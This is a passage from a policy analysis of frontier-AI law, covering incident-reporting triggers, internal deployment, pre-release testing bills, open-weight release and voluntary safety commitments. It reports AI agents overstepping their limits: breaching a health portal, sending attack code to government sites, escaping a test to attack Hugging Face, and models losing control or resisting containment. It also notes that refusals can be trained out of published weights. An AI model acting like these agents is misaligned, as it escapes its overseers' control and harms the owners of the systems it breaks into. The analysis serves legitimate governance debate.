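|---|---|---|---|
| **Australian health statistics portal** | Agent reached non-public files and wrote to a server | No | Yes |
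| **US Department of Education** | One crude injection attempt failed | No | Only if attempts count |
| **Library and Archives Canada** | 13 requests carried attack code, apparently without success | No | Only if attempts count and someone can identify the developer |
| **Other American government sites** | Agents probed aggressively but did not hack | No | No |

Including attempts would be sensible if the law counted a campaign as one incident, because a duty to report each of 200,000 requests separately would be useless.

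California came close to a wider rule, but Winshell reports that lawmakers weakened the provision on hacking so that it applied only after physical harm, while New York's bill at the time required reports even when serious harm was only possible. Reportable incidents under that bill included a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Australian breach would have had a reasonable chance of qualifying. New York then replaced this wording with California's.

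SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" in two different ways. The definition in its whistleblower chapter, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces, includes unauthorised access to model weights that leads only to property damage or loss, and the model doesn't have to be a frontier model. An employee's job may therefore involve guarding against an event that the company would not have to report.

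A wider trigger would mean more reports for officials to handle, but even the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General would be a manageable number. The state would still need a way to separate trivial incidents from alarming ones, and the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists that sorting among the choices California has to make early.

The wider trigger would still depend on someone detecting the incident. California's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has longer to report. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the state, which matters because outsiders found the North American cases in public archives. A law could require developers to keep logs and watch for unauthorised access as well as report incidents. Any power to suspend would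 also have to cover a company's internal experiments, since withdrawing a public chatbot would not have stopped agents in training or testing.

### Keeping the triggers current

The California Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. It must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and align with a federal definition where that suits the Act's purposes. It sends its recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them. The mandatory review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, the part of the law that events in 2026 have tested most. On 1 June, the department stopped taking public input for its first report, weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

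California considered two stronger methods of updating which developers are covered. Its vetoed *SB 1047* would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model each year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an early version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the compute threshold starting in 2027, giving that office a great deal of power over developers. The official who sues companies would also have decided which ones to cover, which is a good reason to give that decision to someone else.

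The European Commission can change the compute threshold and the Annex XIII criteria through delegated acts, which are rules it makes under powers in the parent law. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes.

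British ministers often set thresholds by regulation. For the most important regulations, both Houses of Parliament must approve the text but normally can't amend it. Ministers used this method under the Online Safety Act to set numerical thresholds for which websites have the heaviest duties, with advice from the regulator, Ofcom. The Wikimedia Foundation challenged the resulting regulations because they might cover Wikipedia. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025, but the case shows that even a numerical threshold can cover an organisation that few people had in mind.

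| Method | Who decides | Main check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual review and advice (California)** | Legislature | Ordinary passage of a bill | Legislature may do nothing |
| **Delegated act (EU)** | European Commission | Parliament or Council can block it | Commission may delay proposing a change |
| **Agency regulation (SB 1047)** | Government Operations Agency | Approval by an expert board | Industry may influence the board |
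| **Ministerial regulation (UK)** | Minister | Parliamentary vote and the courts | Parliament normally can't amend the text |

The European and British methods suit thresholds better than California's does, because a test or a number can go out of date within months. Any of these powers should allow officials to lower thresholds as well as raise them, whereas the FRONTIER Act only allows raising them. A legislature worried about abuse could limit how far an official may move a threshold at one time and require the official to publish reasons. It could also require officials to decide by a fixed date, even if they decide to change nothing, so that any delay is visible.

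### Using compute as the first filter

A law can use compute as the first trigger and capability results as the second, because compute is known earlier but capability results are more informative. A developer that starts a training run above the compute threshold would notify the government, secure the model's weights and report incidents. It would then test the model for the dangerous abilities named in the law. Heavier duties, such as outside audits or limits on access, would apply if the model passed the test for one of those abilities or if the developer couldn't rule out that the model had it.

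Designation would bring in models that the compute threshold misses. If a small distilled model below the threshold performed unusually well on a public hacking test, the regulator could designate it and require the full set of tests. A serious incident could also trigger the full set of tests for any model, whatever its compute or earlier scores.

Each stage can miss dangerous models, so the order of the stages affects how reliably each duty applies. Suppose 90 of 100 dangerous models exceed the compute threshold, and tests identify 80 percent of those they examine. The heavier duties then reach 72 models. Designating half of the ten models below the threshold for testing would add four, for a total of 76. Improving the tests to identify 90 percent would add more, raising the total from 72 to 81 without any designation. The figures are invented, but they show why the basic duties should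 not depend on a test result. Security and incident reporting, which depend only on compute, would cover all 90 models from the start.

The heavier duties should also apply automatically once a model reaches the test's passing level, and an official should be able to lift them. If an official had to confirm every result first, a company could keep using the model while it argued about the test.

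## When in a model's life should duties begin, and who bears them after release?

A frontier model can exist for months before customers use it, and its weights can outlast the product built on them, so a legislature has to choose when each duty starts. If a duty starts only after test results are in, the regulator has better evidence, but by then thieves may have copied the weights or the company may have started using the model.

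| Stage | What can go wrong | What a regulator could know | Duties in current laws and bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | The developer starts without adequate security | Chips, planned compute, owners | EU: notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25. New York: large developers must register before developing a frontier model |
| **Training** | Theft of weights; agents attack outside systems | Compute used so far, early test results | California: a large developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights |
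| **Internal deployment** | The model evades oversight or corrupts later research | Test results, logs, what the model has access to | California: confidential summaries of risk |
| **Limited access** | A chosen customer misuses or leaks the model | The customers and what they report | California: transparency report, unless customers are mainly evaluating the model |
| **Public release** | Misuse on a large scale | Full test results | California: transparency report by release day. Two Senate bills: official access 21 or 45 days earlier |
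| **Modification** | New abilities appear, or someone removes the safeguards | What changed, if the modifier is known | California: new report for a substantially modified version |
| **Withdrawal** | Thieves take stored weights; published copies remain in use | Whether the developer still holds the weights | EU: the Commission can order a recall |

Limited access to a model is hard to classify. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, defines "deploy" as letting an outside party use, change, copy or build on a frontier model. A company that gives a model to ten banks has deployed it and must publish a transparency report, even if nobody else can use it. Access for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model doesn't count. This exception is sensible for outside testers, but a company could describe a long customer pilot as an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act, the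 bill before the US House of Representatives, would let a developer that releases a model confidentially for security reasons delay publishing its report, provided it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of release. This option would suit a model like Anthropic's Mythos.

After release, someone has to decide which updates are large enough to need a new report. In California, the developer sets the criteria in its own framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would set them, but the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is *deployed*, such as a new feature. Read literally, this might exclude further training that made a model much better at hacking if the company kept selling it in the same way. Congress could cover such training by adding changes in capability to the definition.

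No duty in SB 53 begins when a developer withdraws a model. But the developer may keep the weights for years, and they remain as useful to a thief as before. A law could require the developer either to keep protecting the weights or to delete them.

### Models that stay inside the company

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) defines *internal deployment* as a developer making a model available for use within the company. Staff might use the model to write software, run experiments or watch the network for intruders. The model may have wide access to the company's systems and fewer safeguards than a commercial product. Laws tied to release do not cover this use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the main transparency duties in California and New York apply only when a third party gets access.

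The omission has become more serious. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under a law triggered by release, a company that did so would have no duties for the models its employees fear most. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

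California's separate duty for internal use is limited. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk only every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and the state would receive their conclusions without the underlying test data. Between two summaries, a company could finish a model, use it for ten weeks to help build its successor, and retire it.

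Few people will see even the conclusions, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. A clause in SB 53 lets the office pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention internal-use summaries. The office's annual report covers only incidents. Legislators may therefore have to decide whether internal use needs stricter rules without seeing what developers have told the state about it.

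The FRONTIER Act would improve on this. The Commerce Department would have to agree to any departure from the three-month schedule, and a licensed outside body would assess internal use by the largest developers at least every six months. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a developer's internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control or theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours.

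It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives arguments on both sides. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and a company might claim that a model which speeds up its own research qualifies. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* rejects this reading because research towards a commercial model is aimed at a product, but acknowledges that the exemption's boundaries are untested.

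Britain has no statute on frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November, lists insufficient controls on internal deployment, training and containment among ten critical gaps in the country's arrangements. Containment belongs on that list because the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test. In September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether developers' tests before deployment were robust enough, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). But more testing would not have prevented the escape unless the law also governed how developers isolate the models they test.

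#### Secrecy, cost and slower research

Developers have reasonable objections to duties at this stage. A report on an unreleased model could show competitors and foreign spies what the developer can do, and an office holding such reports from every developer would be an attractive target for espionage. Confidential filing would keep the reports from competitors. The risk of espionage is a reason to collect test results and descriptions of how the developer uses the model, but leave the weights and training methods with the developer.

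Developers save many versions of a model during training, and assessing each one would be expensive and mostly useless. SB 53 calls for developers to review their assessments before they use a model "extensively" in-house, but doesn't define the word. A clearer trigger would be the first time staff let the model change training code or security systems, or act for long periods without a person approving each step.

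Slower research is a strong objection to requiring approval but a weak one to requiring notice. Suppose a laboratory replaces its main internal model every 30 days and a regulator takes 45 days to approve each one. Staff would always be working with a model at least 45 days old, and the laboratory would submit each new model before the regulator had finished reviewing the previous one. Safety researchers would also have to wait to study the model. If the laboratory only had to file a notice on the first day of extensive use, neither group would have to wait.

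In a September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories asked for more examination of models before internal deployment as well as before release. That seems right for a model that is much more capable than its predecessor or has already evaded controls in a test, but too much for every new version.

### Notice, publication, testing and approval

Before a developer releases a model, a law can require it to notify the government, publish information, submit the model for testing or obtain approval. These duties could apply, for example, when the developer knows that a new model can break into hospital networks.

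A duty to give notice would let officials warn hospitals while the model was still private. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes such a federal bill, introduced on 25 June. Giving notice is cheap and causes no delay, but it works only if the developer has looked for the ability and reports it honestly.

Publication lets outside researchers check the developer's reasoning. But SB 53 allows the report to appear "concurrently with" release, so hospitals might learn of the danger on the same day attackers get the model. Publication is better for holding companies to their commitments over several releases than for warning people about any one release.

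Pre-release testing can find dangers the developer missed. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyses one design, the Secure AI Act, which Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced in July. The bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. An executive order in June had only invited companies to offer their models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Under Warner's bill, a developer that refused access would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the agency's guidance. Developers could still ignore that guidance and release their models.

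The lack of a veto is a real weakness, but testing without one is still useful. Officials who know about the ability can help hospitals prepare, and a company that ignores a written warning will find it harder to defend itself in court. Above all, testing needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release, but would let developers go ahead if it missed a deadline. The institute says such a requirement is only as binding as the agency's capacity allows.

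If approval is required, the developer cannot release the model until an official agrees. Of the four duties, this one offers the most protection when the official is right and does the most harm otherwise. Officials also have a personal reason to be too cautious, because the public will blame the regulator for a disaster but rarely notices when a useful product arrives late. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block models. Some control over access already exists without a clear standard. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) asked the administration what process and standards it uses to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict its development, release or continued use. A legislature should settle that standard before it gives anyone the power to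 block models.

### The 45-day access bill

On 29 September 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass a stronger bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual debate and vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence of how many senators supported it.

According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national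 security.

A right of access does not in itself include the power to refuse a release. The enforceable standards could matter more than the 45 days, because a board that found a breach could enforce them, whereas the National Security Agency could only have given advice under Warner's July bill.

The board's workload depends more on what counts as a new model than on how long each review takes. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 23 new models above 10^26 operations in 2027. If each review took 45 days, the board would have about three models under review at a time, which looks manageable. But if every model also had four updates large enough to need review, the average would rise to 14.

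For the leading developers, 45 days is between a fifth and a quarter of their six- or seven-month lead over open-weight models in hacking. The added delay could be shorter. If a company already spends 30 days on its own final tests and gives the board access when those tests start, the law adds only 15 days.

The bill would also need a rule for reviews that overrun. Allowing release anyway would let models out before an understaffed board had finished checking them, but requiring developers to wait could block release for as long as the board was short of staff. One workable compromise would be to let the board extend the review period once, for a fixed time, with written reasons.

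Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This is a serious objection to a power to stop releases, but less serious for a right to look at models. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders offer a possible answer. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order, and a federal court can then review it. Cruz also warned against legislating hastily. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, replied that companies approaching enormous stock market flotations can't be expected to regulate themselves. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, also wants mandatory testing before deployment.

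Neither side's speeches addressed a larger gap in the bill. The bill's 45-day period is counted back from a release, so the board would have no right to see a model that its developer never meant to release. The board might have learned of the experimental models behind the attack on Hugging Face only through an incident report, after the damage was done.

### Open-weight release

When a company offers a model through its own servers, it can watch for misuse, ban a customer, correct a fault or shut the model down. It loses all of these controls if it publishes the weights, because anyone can copy the files and neither the developer nor a court can recall every copy. An emergency order could stop the company distributing the model, but it would not stop someone in another country from running a copy on a laptop.

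Safeguards are also easier to remove once a model's weights are published. Filters that run on the developer's servers don't come with the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train out the refusals that the developer trained in. A developer that publishes weights should therefore test a version with the refusals removed. Warner's Secure AI Act points in this direction, since it covers a model that "could be modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities.

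The developer of an open-weight model won't usually know who uses it after release, or for what. But the benefits also come from people's freedom to use the model independently. Outside scientists can examine its internal workings and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. A hospital can run it on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Start-ups can build on it without depending on a rival that could raise its prices or withdraw access. *Guardrails for growth* expects low cost and easy access to speed up adoption worldwide, and also calls open-weight models difficult to control once released.

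Supporters of open release add that a new model increases danger only if it can do something that existing ones can't. The argument is good when a similar model is already public, but each company could use it to justify a small increase in danger, and those increases add up. SB 53 reflects only part of the argument. Its exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the source is not a foundation model, so a developer can cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot.

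A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, so there is a strong case for a heavier duty before the weights of the most capable models become public. The Commons committee lists insufficient safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap. A law could require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for a few months first, so that misuse comes to light while the company can still respond. Researchers and start-ups would have to wait longer but would get the same model. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing weights as a substantial modification, so a developer would have to publish a new report even if the model had been on sale for a year. California's law doesn't say this, and a developer could argue that publishing the weights doesn't modify the model.

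The EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from documentation duties only if the licence lets people freely access, use, modify and distribute the model, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it makes access conditional on collecting users' personal data for purposes other than security. Models with systemic risk don't qualify, so free weights alone would not exempt Llama 3.1 405B. Excluding such models is good design, but the Act identifies them mostly by compute, so a small model distilled from a dangerous one could keep the exemption unless the Commission designated the small model as having systemic risk.

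### Who answers for a modified model?

A company that adapts someone else's model may become responsible for it as a provider under EU law if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier becomes a provider only if it uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is one-third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other.

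| Original model | Compute used to modify it | One-third test | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^22, by a bank | 1.27 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25, by a start-up | 1.27 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Invented systemic-risk model, 6 × 10^25, figure published | 5 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^25 | No |
| The same model, figure secret and impossible to estimate | 5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes |

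A new provider's duties cover only the modification, so the start-up would have to document its own training but not Meta's. The original provider may still have duties too, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider trains its model further, the law always treats the result as the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so the provider can't escape its duties by claiming that an update is a new model or someone else's responsibility.

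The one-third test exempts almost every business that fine-tunes a model, as intended, but it has some odd effects. If the original developer keeps its compute secret, its customers can become liable, as the invented model shows. Three companies could also modify the same model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original compute, and nearly double the total compute without any of them becoming a provider.

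More seriously, compute is a poor measure of whether a modification is dangerous. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on 100 examples, which might be enough to start weakening its refusals, takes about 25 million times less compute than the one-third threshold. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. A legislature writing its own rule could explicitly make anyone who knowingly removes safeguards and distributes the result responsible for that version, regardless of the compute used.

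On the most natural reading of California's law, someone who makes a small change to another company's frontier model isn't a frontier developer, because they haven't used 10^26 operations. The original developer still has to assess its own model, but the law doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for the altered version.

Several British proposals would divide responsibility between developers and users. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that a parliamentary committee on human rights wants due diligence duties for both developers and the organisations that deploy AI. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a peer asking ministers in June to consider regulating at the point of development as well as the point of use. The Commons business committee would combine a duty on developers to prevent harm with criminal penalties for misuse. This combination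 makes sense for open-weight models, because developers can act only before release and only users can act afterwards.

#### Distilled models and hosts

A distilled model has its own weights, so it is more naturally a new model than a modification of its parent. The company that trains it should bear the duties for it. This is straightforward when a developer distils its own model, because it knows what the parent can do and can test the smaller model for the same abilities. An outsider who buys access to a model and trains a smaller one on its answers may know much less about the parent, and the parent's developer may not know that the smaller model exists.

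It would be unfair to hold the original developer responsible for a distilled copy it never agreed to. The law could instead require the developer to monitor its own servers for customers collecting answers in bulk. A developer cannot do this for an open-weight model, so in that case the law has to rely on the company that did the distilling, or on officials designating the resulting model.

A repository such as Hugging Face hosts weights that other people upload, while a cloud company may also run them for customers. The American state laws place their duties on developers, so hosting a model doesn't make a company subject to them. In Europe, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer remains responsible for a model that another company builds into a product for the EU market, unless the developer has explicitly excluded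 distribution there.

Requiring a repository to test every file would be expensive and would probably drive small projects off it. A narrower duty would require it to keep uploaders' contact details and remove a model when a regulator orders it to. A company that runs the model can do more, since it controls the machines and can cut off customers who misuse them. Neither can do anything about copies that people have already downloaded, including copies of models from foreign developers whom the regulator can't reach.

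## What does a statute add to voluntary commitments?

Many duties in the frontier laws began as voluntary commitments. Leading developers have made three prominent sets of these to governments, at the White House in 2023, at the Seoul summit in 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to have staff and outsiders test models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased weights from theft, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to publish each model's abilities and limits, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, study risks to society, and build AI for purposes such as detecting cancer early. Eight more companies, among them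 Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, later made similar promises, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. The original seven intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same subjects came into force.

The Seoul commitments were narrower but more demanding. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to assess risks throughout a model's life. A company that couldn't keep a model's risks below its own thresholds would not develop or release the model at all. Each company also agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

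Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Developers monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure the models don't break into other people's systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses it independently. A committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

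The clause about breaking into systems responds to recent events. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Unlike the Seoul commitments, however, none of the four layers includes a level of risk at which a company must stop.

The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the signatories agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies promised only that they "will aim to" hold the board committee's meeting by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in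 The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In October the administration's AI task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

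Breaking the accord is therefore not an offence in itself. A company that did so might still be liable under general laws against misleading consumers or investors, but someone would have to prove that a loosely worded promise had misled them. Officials could also punish the company informally, for instance by withholding government contracts. That could hurt much more than a fine, but the company would have no published standard to meet and perhaps no one to appeal to.

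### Did they keep their promises?

The most systematic check on the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

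The zeros mean that eleven companies made a promise, three years ago or soon after, that outsiders still couldn't check in 2025. They don't prove that the companies' security is bad, because Wang and colleagues could count only public evidence, and no sensible company publishes everything about its defences.

The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a framework. In March 2025, the evaluator METR counted frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies that had joined by then. One of the twelve, xAI, had published only a draft. It said it would finish the document within three months but took about six.

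Other disputes are harder to settle. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge to be open about its testing. Google said it had kept its commitments and that the first release was experimental. The Seoul text set no date for such reports, so either side can defend its reading, and no tribunal can decide between them.

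Publication is also weak evidence that a framework is good. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used 65 criteria to compare the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Hardly any company had quantified the risk it would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development.

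#### Changes of mind

A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it promised to disclose publicly if it did so.

Anthropic made a larger change. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. In February 2026 it removed this unilateral commitment. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no single company could achieve the strongest security measures without government help. Anthropic instead promised a public safety roadmap and regular risk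 reports, and separately listed the measures it thought the whole industry should take.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time magazine that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm. A simpler criticism is that Anthropic had competitors in 2023, so it could have foreseen that pausing would put it at a commercial disadvantage. A pledge to pause is useful mainly when pausing has that effect.

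Still, if Anthropic's reasoning is right, it is one of the strongest arguments for legislation a company could make, because a developer that can't risk stopping alone could stop if the law made its rivals stop too.

### Four ways to put a promise into law

Suppose a developer announces that outside experts will test every new model for three weeks before release. A competitor then launches an impressive model, and the developer cuts the test to one week. Whether the cut has legal consequences depends on how the legislature has used the promise.

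| What the law requires | Is the one-week test a breach of the law? | Could the developer avoid a breach by changing its promise first? |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing specific to AI** | No, unless it misled customers or investors | Yes |
| **Publish a framework of its own design** | No | Yes |
| **Follow the published framework** | Yes | Yes |
| **Meet a legal minimum of three weeks** | Yes | No |
| **Follow an approved code that specifies three weeks, or comply by other adequate means** | Yes, unless the developer shows that its own method satisfies the underlying duty | No |

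Even a bare duty to publish has some value. It would have required eight of the companies that made the Seoul commitments to each produce a document, which investors, journalists and employees could have compared with what the company did.

California's SB 53 lets large developers change the frameworks that it requires them to publish and follow. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, and did not prevent it from doing so. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and treats its older policy, which contained the pledge, as voluntary. Any company can do the same, putting the commitments it is sure it can meet in the document that regulators enforce and its more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy.

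The main difficulty with punishing only broken promises is that it encourages companies to make vague ones. A lawyer who sees "three weeks" in a draft framework will suggest "an appropriate period", which makes the company safer from prosecution but tells the public less. California's $1 million fine is too small to make this effect very strong, since a company with annual turnover of $20 billion takes in that much about every 26 minutes. A much larger fine would deter more breaches, but it would also make vague drafting more attractive.

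A statute can deal with that problem directly by setting minimum content. California's ten compulsory subjects are a weak version, because a developer has to write about each subject but chooses how strict to be. A stronger version would set how long outside testing must last or how secure the model weights must be. The legislature would then have to find wording that a court can apply, which is easy for a three-week test but hard for "intolerable risk". The Tony Blair Institute paper described the Seoul pledges as sensible but warned that not all of them would translate easily into legal requirements.

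#### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes general duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 describes in detail how to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for providers of models with systemic risk.

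Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework, defines in advance which risks it will accept, and sends the Commission a report on each model before putting it on the market. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation of people. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

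More than two dozen companies signed the code in the summer of 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

The Act's duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission suggests that such developers compare their own measures with the code's and explain how those measures meet the Act, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. If Meta chose not to use outside evaluators, for example, it would have to convince officials that its internal tests were adequate. A signatory can point to the code instead, and the Commission takes its commitments under the code into account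 when setting a fine.

However, signing the code does not conclusively prove compliance, and the Commission can still investigate whether the company does what the code requires. Formal European standards, once they exist, will give companies a stronger legal presumption of compliance.

This is the best of the four methods for duties that need technical detail, because it gives cautious companies a clear way to comply while leaving inventive ones some freedom. It also depends heavily on the regulator, because the Commission has to judge whether Meta's alternative is as good, and the Commission's evaluation unit is small.

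Meta's position shows how much the form of a commitment matters to companies. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the American accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta was willing to accept outside auditors and board oversight when no regulator could enforce the commitment.

### What a voluntary system does well

Speed is the most obvious advantage. Zuckerberg started thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before the signing, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. On the very day that six companies signed it, Senator Cruz blocked Warner's bill in the Senate. The accord's auditors are also due a year before Illinois starts to require any. (Whether they will have audited anything by then is another matter.)

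Voluntary commitments can also draw on expertise that legislatures lack. Developers invented the safety framework, and they learn first when a test stops working or a safeguard fails. An engineer can change an internal procedure the same day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance prefers this kind of cooperation to regulation.

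A company may be more candid with officials about a near miss if the report can't become evidence against it. Several of the 2026 incidents came to light partly because developers disclosed them. But voluntary candour has limits, since OpenAI allegedly gave investigators a figure for losses of control about three times the one it gave the public. A law can also protect people who report. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional breach of flight rules to a NASA-run system can generally avoid a penalty for it, and a frontier statute could treat prompt incident reports similarly.

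Access is the most delicate of the four. Safety institutes have tested unreleased models because companies agreed to let them, and a company that expects to be prosecuted may hand over only the minimum. But voluntary access goes only as far as the company wants. Trump's June order asking developers for early access to their models was originally meant to include a 90-day review. The version he signed after a postponement cut it to 30 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

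### What only a law can do

A statute applies even to companies that don't want to sign voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting in September but stayed out of the accord, and no Chinese developer is a party to it. SB 53 imposes duties on any company that meets its thresholds, whether or not the company has signed.

A legal duty matters more when developers compete. Suppose three laboratories would each lose $200 million in sales by delaying a launch for a month of testing, but only if the other two launched without delay. Each might prefer that all three test, yet skip the test because it expects the others to skip it. A legal duty on all three removes that reason to skip. It also avoids the risk that competition authorities will treat an agreement among rivals to delay their products as a cartel.

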